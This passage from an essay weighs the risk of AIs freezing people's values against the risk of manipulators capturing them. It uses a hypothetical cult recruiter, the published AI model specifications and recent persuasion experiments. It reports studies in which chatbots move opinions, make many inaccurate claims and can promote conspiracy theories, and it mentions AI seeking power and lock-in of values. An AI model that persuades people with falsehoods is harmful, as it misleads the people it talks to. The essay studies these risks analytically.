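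It makes less sense for Joan. Suppose her fondness for Peter conflicts with her principles at a level of 0.3 for ten years, while the fellowship causes a conflict of 0.8 for one year and then none, because she has given in completely. With $\gamma = 1$, the total is 3 for the friendship and 0.8 for the fellowship, so a limit of 2 would allow the fellowship and forbid the friendship. The sum covers everything that happens to her, so the conflict over Peter counts even though the AI didn't cause it. An AI under this limit would have a reason to settle her doubts early, and in 1986 the easiest way was to settle them against Peter.

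Plain rules such as "wait until the grief has passed" avoid this difficulty, but a manipulator can read or guess them. If Joan listens to people she has known for years, the recruiter can spend years getting to know her. If she always asks two friends before a big decision, he can recruit the friends first. Each rule slows him down and makes him work harder, which protects people whose savings aren't worth the trouble but does less for anyone with a lot of influence.

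The rules themselves may also need to change. A planter in 1820 might have sincerely resolved to trust only gentlemen of good standing, which excludes everyone he enslaves. He needs some way to amend that rule. If any amendment has to satisfy the existing rules, the people he enslaves can't persuade him to change it, because he still listens only to gentlemen. But if he can amend the rules whenever he likes, a recruiter will begin by asking him to change them.

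### Waiting before acting

A waiting period leaves Joan free to change her mind about anything. When she asks for something that breaks sharply with her record, the AI delays acting on it until a set date, then does it if she still wants it.

Waiting removes most whims. If half of all passing enthusiasms fade each month, about one in 4,000 will last a year. *Constructive Alignment* reviews psychological research that gives two more reasons to wait. Hunger, arousal and scarcity temporarily change what people want. Acting on a preference can also strengthen it. People tend to value an option more after choosing it, especially if they were unsure at first, and they tend to stick with a failing project they have already invested in. Once Joan has given her savings to the fellowship, she has a strong motive to believe it deserved them.

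The wait can be longer for actions that are harder to undo. Joan can follow a letter to her representative with another that says the opposite, so her AI might send the first one the next morning. It probably can't get her savings back once they're transferred, so it might delay the transfer for two years. The AI can treat the letter and the transfer differently in this way without forming an opinion of Peter or the recruiter.

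That is partly luck. The planter who wants to free the people he enslaves is asking for something permanent, so the same rule would keep them enslaved for two more years. It would help if the AI delayed only requests to start something and followed requests to stop immediately. From the day he asked, it would stop pursuing runaways and enforcing work, and only the legal papers would wait. But this change could also help the recruiter, who wants the AI to stop warning Joan about his letters.

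He can also get around the waiting period by writing every week, so that her enthusiasm has no time to fade, or by asking for a small monthly payment instead of everything at once. A short wait wouldn't stop even an amateur, since ten minutes with a canvasser changed people's views for at least three months. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), whom Tomašev and colleagues cite, found that brief conversations with an AI weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories for at least two months.

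A waiting period would probably reveal more if Joan spent it away from the person persuading her. Peter wouldn't mind if she took a summer off from the office to think, but many cults would object strongly, so Joan's AI could learn something from the fellowship's reaction. This test could miss a cleverer fellowship, which would let her go once it was confident that she would come back.

### Putting the hard questions off

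The designs so far protect one person at a time, but Christiano has also proposed protecting everybody by separating deliberation from competition. Deliberation is how people work out what they want, learn from each other and settle disagreements. Competition includes making money, running political campaigns, advertising and fighting wars. It rewards people for adopting whatever views help them win, so if two people compete for years and plan to deliberate afterwards, competing will have changed them by the time they start.

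His characters Alice and Bob could agree to stop competing until they have finished thinking. That asks a lot, because they would have to halt any economic development that might give one of them an advantage. Instead, they could let their AIs compete for them and keep them safe while they think at their own speed. Once Alice and Bob know what they want, they tell the AIs how to use whatever influence the AIs have gathered.

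Christiano would delay only the large and lasting decisions. Meanwhile, people would go on talking, raising children and changing their minds, and he wants this to happen slowly and in familiar ways. He imagined the delay lasting ten years or more, perhaps a generation, although he later doubted there would be that much time. This freeze restricts moral growth much less than an anchor that holds each person to her old views.

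But AIs still have to act while people deliberate, and *Eliciting latent knowledge* proposes that they take care of the basics according to people's current moral views. How bad that is depends on those views. In Virginia in 1820, the basics would have included returning people who had escaped slavery, and many enslaved people would have died before the deliberation ended.

Separation could also weaken some of the forces that produce moral growth. Sugar boycotts, petitions and slave revolts count, or nearly count, as competition under Christiano's definition. If a planter's AI shields him from their effects so that he can think in peace, he loses much of his reason to think about slavery at all.

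Persuasion doesn't fit on either side of the line, because Alice needs to hear Bob's arguments but Bob has a motive to choose them for their effect. They could think separately for a long time and then meet again, but Dai doubts they would still trust each other. Once people suspect that a friend's new idea may be part of an attack, they will stop learning from each other, and they may not be able to start again when the danger is over.

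Christiano accepts that Alice or Bob might turn hostile while they were apart, and that this would make it very hard to negotiate in good faith. They could show each other detailed records of what had happened to them in the meantime, or each join a new community whose origins everyone could check. He calls these ideas exotic, and they would be hard to carry out among eight billion people.

Dai also doubts that people deliberate well when nothing forces them to. In his view, the European Enlightenment's habits of reasoning spread largely through conquest, or because other societies adopted them to keep up. Without that pressure, they might drift like fashions in clothing. Christiano shares part of this worry. A community with terrible habits of thought would normally lose ground to people with more accurate beliefs, but under full separation it keeps its resources and may spend them on something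 insane. He still favours separation, but would keep some safer kinds of competition, such as countries trying to be good places to live.

A patient manipulator could wait for the freeze to end, or try to influence the decision about whether it has ended. Getting people to make irrevocable commitments during the freeze would work even better. The power to lock in a poor view is among Christiano's largest concerns about AI once alignment is solved, and he is inclined to restrict some of the binding commitments that AI would make possible. A permanent anchor is a commitment of that kind, so his approach might not let people choose one.

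### Loosening the anchor when someone falls behind

Tomašev and colleagues propose an anchor that adjusts itself. It varies both the AI's pull on a person, $\alpha$, and the refresh rate, $\lambda$. Let *g* be the distance between her values and the ones that would serve her best in her present surroundings. Both settings now depend on it:

$\alpha_{new} = \alpha - \eta\alpha g^2 + \rho(\alpha_0 - \alpha)$

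$\lambda = \lambda_0 + \mu g^2$

Here $\alpha_0$ and $\lambda_0$ are the normal settings, and $\eta$, $\rho$ and $\mu$ determine how sharply the AI reacts. When she is far from her surroundings, the pull weakens and the updates speed up. When she has caught up, both go back to normal. If the distance stays at *g*, the pull settles at

$\alpha = \dfrac{\rho}{\rho + \eta g^2}\,\alpha_0$

so it falls to half its normal strength when $\eta g^2 = \rho$.

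Tomašev and colleagues simulated a sudden change in a person's surroundings and compared an adaptive pull with a fixed pull of 0.8. The fixed pull held the person near her old values, while the adaptive one let her move away from them. But weakening the pull was not enough by itself, because the AI's picture of her stayed near her old values. Once she had adapted and the pull recovered, it began to draw her back. Updating the picture faster while the pull was weakened largely solved this. They warn that very rapid updating may itself make behaviour swing back and forth.

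The gain could also be large under steady change. An AI that updated its picture very slowly left a person 0.44 behind her surroundings. With $\mu$ set to 1, an arbitrary choice, the same equations leave her only about 0.16 behind, even if the pull keeps its normal strength.

All of this assumes that the AI can measure *g*, which requires knowing which values would serve Joan best. Tomašev and colleagues say that a real system would have to rely on proxy signals. The obvious ones work badly. If the AI uses the opinions of the people around Joan, the fellowship can mislead it just by surrounding her. While she still hesitates, the AI finds a wide gap between her views and those of everyone she knows, concludes that she has fallen behind, and stops anchoring to her old values just when they might have protected her.

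National opinion is harder for one recruiter to move, but it fails in another way because the equations use the square of Joan's distance from it, which is the same whether she is behind the rest of the country or somebody has led her away from it. As she becomes devoted to the fellowship, she moves further from what most Americans think, so the AI updates its picture of her faster to match her new devotion.

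Loosening the anchor only when a person moves towards national opinion would make it easier to join a majority than to leave one. The AI would have let a Virginian in 1820 drop his objections to slavery much more easily than his neighbour could acquire them. A person's contentment is no better a signal of when to loosen the anchor, because converts are often very contented.

The designers of an adaptive anchor don't have to choose a date or a refresh rate, but they do need a measure of which surroundings should be allowed to change a person. Building that measure is about as hard as telling growth from capture.

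### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

AI companies already have to decide how far a model should follow a user's immediate wishes, and they publish documents describing the behaviour they aim for. Anthropic replaced its document, which it calls a constitution, in January 2026. *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) describes a shift towards teaching the model how to think as well as what to do. According to the news site Storyboard18, the constitution says that Claude should look beyond what a user wants right now to their "long-term flourishing".

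Long-term flourishing can differ from a person's earlier preferences. Joan's AI in 1985 could have decided that she would flourish more if she got over her dislike of gay men, whatever she had told it. The phrase is closest to a reflective standard, since most people would probably endorse their own flourishing if they thought about it. But it leaves the model to judge what flourishing is, and the fellowship would say that it offers its members flourishing.

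OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, puts more weight on what people intend. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a revised Model Spec organised around five values. The first is faithfulness to human intent. Another is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A new passage covers how the model should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what someone wants.

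Earlier preferences therefore count as evidence. If Joan has often said that she never gives money to strangers, that is a reason to question whether she really means to make the transfer. Her past statements are a weak anchor at most, since they help to interpret her present wishes but don't overrule them. OpenAI's approach leans towards what she wants now, interpreted in light of her past, while Anthropic's leans somewhat more towards what would be good for her over time.

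OpenAI gave a principled reason for its choice in March 2026, explaining that if its models used the company's own view of what is good for society to decide which instructions to obey, the company would be ruling on morality at a very broad level. A developer who programmed an AI to side with the Joan of 1985, or with the Joan of 2005, would face the same objection on a smaller scale.

General principles give less guidance than they seem to, because Joan's two requests are difficult for both companies. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. An assistant following either company's approach would presumably help with Joan's letter. It might well question the transfer, but if she had been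 a contented member for a year and calmly repeated the request, being faithful to her intent would favour making the transfer.

These documents also act as a kind of anchor on everyone who uses the models. Tomašev and colleagues added a set of developer-chosen values to their simulations and found that it drew different groups towards a common position, even when people had little influence on each other. They expect a document that relies on judgement to work better in new circumstances than one made of strict rules. The company can rewrite either kind whenever it likes, so a patient manipulator might find it more efficient to persuade the few people who edit the document than to write to Joan.

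## How the cost of freezing compares with the cost of capture

A stricter anchor prevents more capture but also more growth, so how strict it should be depends on whether capture or lost growth would do more harm. If manipulators rarely succeed, an anchored Joan misses what she would have learned from Peter and gets protection she hardly needed. If they usually succeed, she may do better to keep her 1985 views, including her prejudice, than to end up wanting whatever the most persistent recruiter wants.

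We can compare the losses from freezing and capture by asking how likely each one is, how bad it would be, how many people it would affect at once, how long it would last, and whether anyone could undo it. We can learn a good deal about freezing from history, but less about capture by AI, because no manipulator in the past could hold a separate conversation with every voter in a country. We have to rely mostly on experiments from the last few years for evidence about capture by AI.

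### How far a chatbot can move people

The largest experiments, which were British, are reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In them, 19 language models argued with 76,977 adults about 707 political issues. Each participant rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes to a model instructed to persuade them, and rated the statement again. On average, they ended up 9.4 points closer to the model's side than people who had no such conversation. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, and those who disagreed at the start by 26.5.

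Personal information about the participant added less than half a point, so the recruiter's careful research on Joan might not have helped a chatbot much. The models were most persuasive when told to supply facts and evidence. When they imitated deep canvassing, the approach used in the doorstep conversations in Miami, they did worse than when simply told to be persuasive. But nearly 30% of the factual claims from the most persuasive setups were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. And a manipulator wouldn't need a large budget, because some extra training made a small, freely available model at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models.

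AI seems to do more than make ordinary human persuasion easier to produce. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI persuaded people more than strong human opponents did, including world-champion debaters. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a £1,000 prize. They moved people by 8.3 points, and the AI moved them by 4.6 points more. Practising against the AI didn't close the gap. The debaters drew level only when the researchers slowed the AI to human speed and cut its messages to about 50 words, which reduced the number of checkable claims it made from about 37 per conversation to 12. False claims seemed to work about as well as true ones, and participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false.

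The researchers also tested behaviour, though with very little at stake. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, talking to a professional fundraiser raised the average gift by about 7p, and talking to the AI raised it by about 21p.

Most of these effects wore off. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to 2,782 people who had discussed political issues five to ten months earlier. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect, or any effect of the AI or the humans on donations. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.

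That is reassuring about a single conversation, but Joan's recruiter wrote every week. As Beth Barnes (2021) points out in *Risks from AI persuasion*, a manipulator only has to win someone's trust and have her come back before the effect fades. We don't yet know whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or strengthen it. The participants were also paid to talk to strangers about policy. Outside an experiment, many people would close the window after a minute, while others might talk for years to an AI they had come to love.

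### Towards the truth or away from it

An AI can change someone's mind without capturing her. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked believers in conspiracy theories to describe a theory and the evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then answered that evidence over three rounds of conversation, while a control group talked to it about something else. Belief in the theory fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later. Belief in unrelated conspiracy theories fell too. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims true and none false.

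The main result looks sound despite problems with the data. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the journal issued an expression of concern after the researchers found inconsistencies. In a summary of the journal's notice, Phelan explains that they had not applied their screening rules as the paper described, and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public dataset. The corrected data that Costello and colleagues released in September 2026 cover 2,044 believers and still show belief falling by about 20%. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, a separate paper by Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), found that such conversations work even when people think they are talking to a human.

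Correcting a factual belief can also soften a prejudice. The ADL, an American organisation that fights antisemitism, describes an experiment with 1,224 adults who endorsed an antisemitic conspiracy theory. After an AI argued against the theory, they believed it less, and those who had started with an unfavourable view of Jews came to view them more favourably. Most people would count this as moral growth, and tying the AI only to a person's earlier ends, not their factual beliefs, would have allowed it.

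Unfortunately, the same method can also mislead people. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had models argue for conspiracy theories as well as against them, and found that people aren't inherently harder to mislead than to inform. But debunking produced more of the large changes in belief. It also greatly improved the mock social media posts that participants wrote, while promoting a theory had little effect on them. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to try.

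This suggests a defence that doesn't hold anyone's values fixed. If Joan's own AI checked the recruiter's factual claims, including his claim that the world would end in 2007, it would remove much of what made him persuasive and leave her free to learn from Peter. Fact-checking is weaker against a manipulator who carefully selects true facts, and it doesn't help with a purely moral claim. DeliberationBench found that chatbots with no instructions to persuade tended to move average opinion in the same direction as informed public deliberation, so a chatbot's influence depends a lot on who instructs it.

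### From an opinion to a value

Someone who moves ten points on a housing policy may still want what she wanted before, and has perhaps only learned that the policy would cost less than she thought. Sharma and colleagues, who studied real conversations with Claude, define values as deeper principles that apply across many situations and shape how a person judges them. None of the experiments on political persuasion measures values in this sense. The small change in moral judgements that Teng and colleagues found comes closer, but judging a manager more strictly for promoting his nephew is a much smaller change than finding a new purpose in life. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) conclude in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* that people give such advice some weight without simply obeying it.

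But a manipulator may not need to change any values, because a false belief like the recruiter's prophecy can redirect Joan's AI just as well. The persuasion experiments are therefore better evidence about the risk that manipulation will change an AI's actions than about value capture in the strict sense.

The study of Claude found no actual distortion of anyone's value judgements, but it also counted conversations that could lead to it. During a week in December 2025, between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 conversations had severe potential for this, for example because a user said she trusted only Claude's ethical guidance. Severe potential for a distorted picture of reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would be 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind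 of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software.

Users nearly always asked for the moral verdicts, and hardly any pushed back. No recruiter was involved and Claude wasn't trying to win them over, so the study is useful evidence about accidental influence but poor evidence about deliberate capture. We also can't work out from the rates how likely any one person is to be affected, because the cases are likely to cluster among a vulnerable few. If someone had 1,000 conversations a year, each with an independent 0.048% chance of leaving her with a distorted picture of reality, her risk would be 38% a year, which is probably far too high an estimate for most people.

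### The two losses side by side

| | Freezing | Capture |
|---|---|---|
| How likely? | Certain for strictly anchored people whose views would have improved, but on most subjects few adults change | Rarely visible in ordinary use, and unknown where someone tries hard |
| How bad? | As bad as values people already live by | As bad as the manipulator's aims |
| How many at once? | Everyone with the same kind of anchor | Everyone the manipulator can reach |
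| How long? | Until someone updates the anchor or stops the AI | Mostly under a year after one conversation, but perhaps far longer with repeated contact |
| Can anyone undo it? | Yes, if someone has the authority to update the anchor | Often, if the person hears a correction and hasn't already given everything away |

The likelihoods of freezing and capture are hard to compare because capture becomes more likely when there is more to gain from it. Nobody would spend a year persuading Joan to redirect an AI that only writes her letters, but many people would if it managed her savings, voted her shares and negotiated for her. Rates from today's chatbots may therefore be a poor guide to a world in which AIs hold most of the influence. Freezing doesn't become more likely in that world, but it does more harm as people come to depend on their AIs.

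The worst case for frozen values is known, because people have already lived with those values, but the known cases include slavery. A manipulator's aims could be worse than anything people have lived with, though they needn't be bad. Abolitionists wanted to change people's minds too, and so does the ADL. Still, there is some reason for pessimism about whoever wins a contest of persuasion. Barnes argues that the ideologies that grow are often those whose followers are pressed to convert others and keep their children from leaving, and that better persuasion would make an ideology's success depend less on whether it is true.

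Freezing keeps people's disagreements as well as their mistakes. Anchors set in 1988 would have preserved the views of the 12% of Americans who supported same-sex marriage, so children could still have found that view among adults. A successful manipulator with access to everyone would leave fewer alternatives. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies could gain this kind of influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for. People's suspicion of the models may limit that influence. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* tested ChatGPT's arguments against economic misconceptions and found that a model is less persuasive when people think it is biased.

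Whether a loss can be undone depends partly on what happened in the meantime. When Costello and colleagues had an AI argue for a conspiracy theory, later corrections reversed the effect. But a correction wouldn't get Joan's savings back, and updating a planter's anchor wouldn't give anyone back the years they had spent enslaved.

### A break-even sum

A small calculation illustrates how strong a manipulator has to be before an anchor is worth having. The example is made up and doesn't come from any of the studies above.

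Put the best values a person could hold at 0 on a line. Her old values are at distance *m* from 0, and the manipulator wants to bring her to distance *a* on the same side. At each step, experience moves her a fraction *w* of the way towards 0, and the manipulator moves her a fraction *c* of the way towards *a*. If she has no anchor and is at *V*, her position changes by

$-wV + c(a - V)$

She stops moving when this is zero, which happens at

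$V = \dfrac{ca}{w+c}$

A perfect anchor keeps her at *m*. She therefore ends up closer to the best values with an anchor only if $ca/(w+c)$ is greater than *m*, or

$\dfrac{a}{m} > 1 + \dfrac{w}{c}$

Let *w* be 0.05, the learning rate that Google DeepMind's researchers used in their simulations, and let the manipulator's target be at 1:

| Strength of manipulator, *c* | Where she settles without an anchor | The anchor is better if *a*/*m* exceeds |
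|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.02 | 51 |
| 0.01 | 0.17 | 6 |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 1.25 |

The anchor helps against a weak manipulator only if the person's old values were already very good. Against a manipulator who pulls as hard as experience does, it helps whenever the manipulator's target is more than twice as far from the best values as she was at the start. It never helps if the target is better than her old values.

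The answer can differ for different values held by the same person. Suppose Joan's 1985 attitude to money was at 0.1 and her attitude to homosexuality at 0.7, and a manipulator with a strength of 0.05 wants to move both to 1. The ratios are 10 and about 1.4, so she should anchor her attitude to money and leave her attitude to homosexuality free. But in 1985 she would have put both close to 0, so she could use the formula only if she already knew which of her views were wrong.

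The calculation also assumes that everyone meets a manipulator. If only one person in four does, and the rest reach the best values, anchoring everyone lowers the average distance only when *a*/*m* exceeds 24 for *c* = 0.01, or 8 for *c* = 0.05. These thresholds fall by half if harm grows with the square of the distance, so that one person at 0.8 does more damage than four at 0.2. Squaring the distance may be right if a few captured people with powerful AIs can do great harm.

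The manipulator can also lower *w*. If the fellowship cuts Joan off from her old friends and her experience pulls on her only a fifth as hard, the threshold for *c* = 0.01 falls from 6 to 2. By contrast, two rival manipulators who pull equally hard towards opposite extremes cancel out in this model and leave her at 0, though in real life they might only exhaust her.

The assumption that favours growth most is that experience always moves her values towards the good. If experience mostly makes them drift, she loses much less by giving up its influence. The calculation also favours the anchor in some ways, by assuming that nobody can tamper with it and that she chose it before anyone manipulated her. It leaves out what her AI does to other people before her values settle.

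### What people who have considered the risks think

Barnes guessed in 2021 that the threat from persuasive AI was perhaps a tenth as large as the threat from more standard alignment failures, in which an AI pursues power for itself. She reasoned that evolution should have made people hard to manipulate in short encounters with strangers, and that political canvassing usually has small effects. She also thought persuasive AI might arrive only shortly before AI that could make long-term plans, and persuasion would be just one of that later AI's tools.

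She qualified the figure by noting that the two risks overlap, and thought it might be equally reasonable to say that a quarter of alignment-failure scenarios would involve large-scale persuasion. She gave a 15% chance that highly competent persuasion would be possible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods. By highly competent she meant that about half of people, after talking to an AI they knew might be lying, would trust it above their other sources for the next few days. She gave 30% each for an AI companion with the influence of an opinionated partner and for an assistant so useful that people let it filter their news. She called these numbers "very made-up".

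The newer experiments give some reason to revise her view of short encounters, since fifteen minutes with a chatbot now persuades people more than a champion debater does. But they don't show anything close to the highly competent persuader she described, and the long relationships that worried her more remain largely untested. A commenter on her essay thought she focused too much on exotic cases. He thought cheaper censorship and somewhat better propaganda would be dangerous enough, even if nobody ever befriended a chatbot.

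Barnes compared persuasion with AIs that seize power, so we can't use her estimate to judge whether capture is worse than freezing. But her account of capture suggests that the two are linked. People who fear manipulation by somebody else's AI will want to hear only from sources that share their ideology, and will want the same for their children. She expects this could stop moral progress and split society into isolated groups that can't cooperate. Much of the growth that an anchor would block might therefore not happen without one either. She also warns that careful efforts to make AI truthful could lock in our existing biases, because somebody has to decide what counts as true.

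Christiano worries much less about slow change between generations than about other ways people's values might drift, which makes sense if people want their descendants to make up their own minds. By that reasoning, keeping an AI tied to a person's preferences after that person dies is especially hard to justify, because it prevents the kind of change that worries him least.

### Would a freeze stay temporary?

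One could accept freezing a person's values for a while to keep options open. A captured person may be unable to recover, whereas someone whose values were frozen can still reconsider them once the danger has passed. This is a good argument if the freeze ends. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman explain why it might not have to end in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023).

They assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. An institution run by such AIs could store its goals in great detail as AI minds that judge new situations as its founders would have. One example they give of a goal is "Always do what some particular group of humans would have wanted." This goal would anchor a whole civilisation to that group's preferences without ever updating them.

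Copying errors wouldn't gradually change an AI's values if the institution running it kept several copies. Suppose each copy of a piece of data has an independent 1% chance of damage. If the institution keeps three copies and uses the version that most of them share, the chance of an error falls to about 1 in 3,400. With five copies, it is about 1 in 100,000. Keeping the copies far apart protects them from local disasters. If the AI's values start to shift as it learns, the institution can restart an earlier version and ask that one instead.

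Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are especially confident that a civilisation on Earth could stay stable for millions of years, since it could give up all growth and new technology if it had to. They think a society that lasts a trillion years is more likely than not to be possible, unless aliens interfere, and say its feasibility deserves a probability of at least 20%. They are less sure about keeping the AIs' values fixed than about storing the goals, because they can't rule out every source of drift. These are judgements about what is possible, not predictions that anyone will do it, and they apply equally to an institution that a manipulator has captured.

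An ultra-stable institution's response to doubt matters most for moral growth. Its overseers could look for signs that an AI had begun to question the founding principles, and redesign it. Under such a system in Virginia in 1820, a planter's AI that began to wonder whether slavery was wrong would have been treated as malfunctioning. A very cautious institution could forbid any reasoning that might change its values, which would end progress in philosophy.

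Death would no longer help to change entrenched views either. Governments have often changed course when leaders died, and the economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. The size of the effect is uncertain, since an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that dictators would stay in power only about four years longer on average if they didn't age. But AIs needn't age, and they could keep following the views of people who died long ago.

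People might lock in their values gradually, without ever deciding to do so on a particular day. Forethought describes how a group could secure a few decades of stability, then use what it had learned to extend them to centuries. AI might speed up technology and politics so much that people would want extra stability just to live out their lives safely. Once they had built the institutions to provide it, making it last longer might take little extra effort.

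Small risks also add up over long periods. If a society had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of entering a state it could never leave, it would have about a 63% chance of doing so within 1,000 years. That state could result from a successful capture or a freeze that nobody ended. Some stability might therefore be needed to prevent a worse kind, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it could be good to make an institution stable against everything except a few accepted sources of change, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. A manipulator would try to influence those too, so this limits the opportunities for capture but doesn't eliminate them.

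Someone must also have the power to end the freeze, which raises the same difficulty as amending the planter's rules about whom to trust. A fixed end date needs nobody's consent, but it works only if the AI can't extend it and the people the AI serves haven't already used the AI to make their decisions irreversible.
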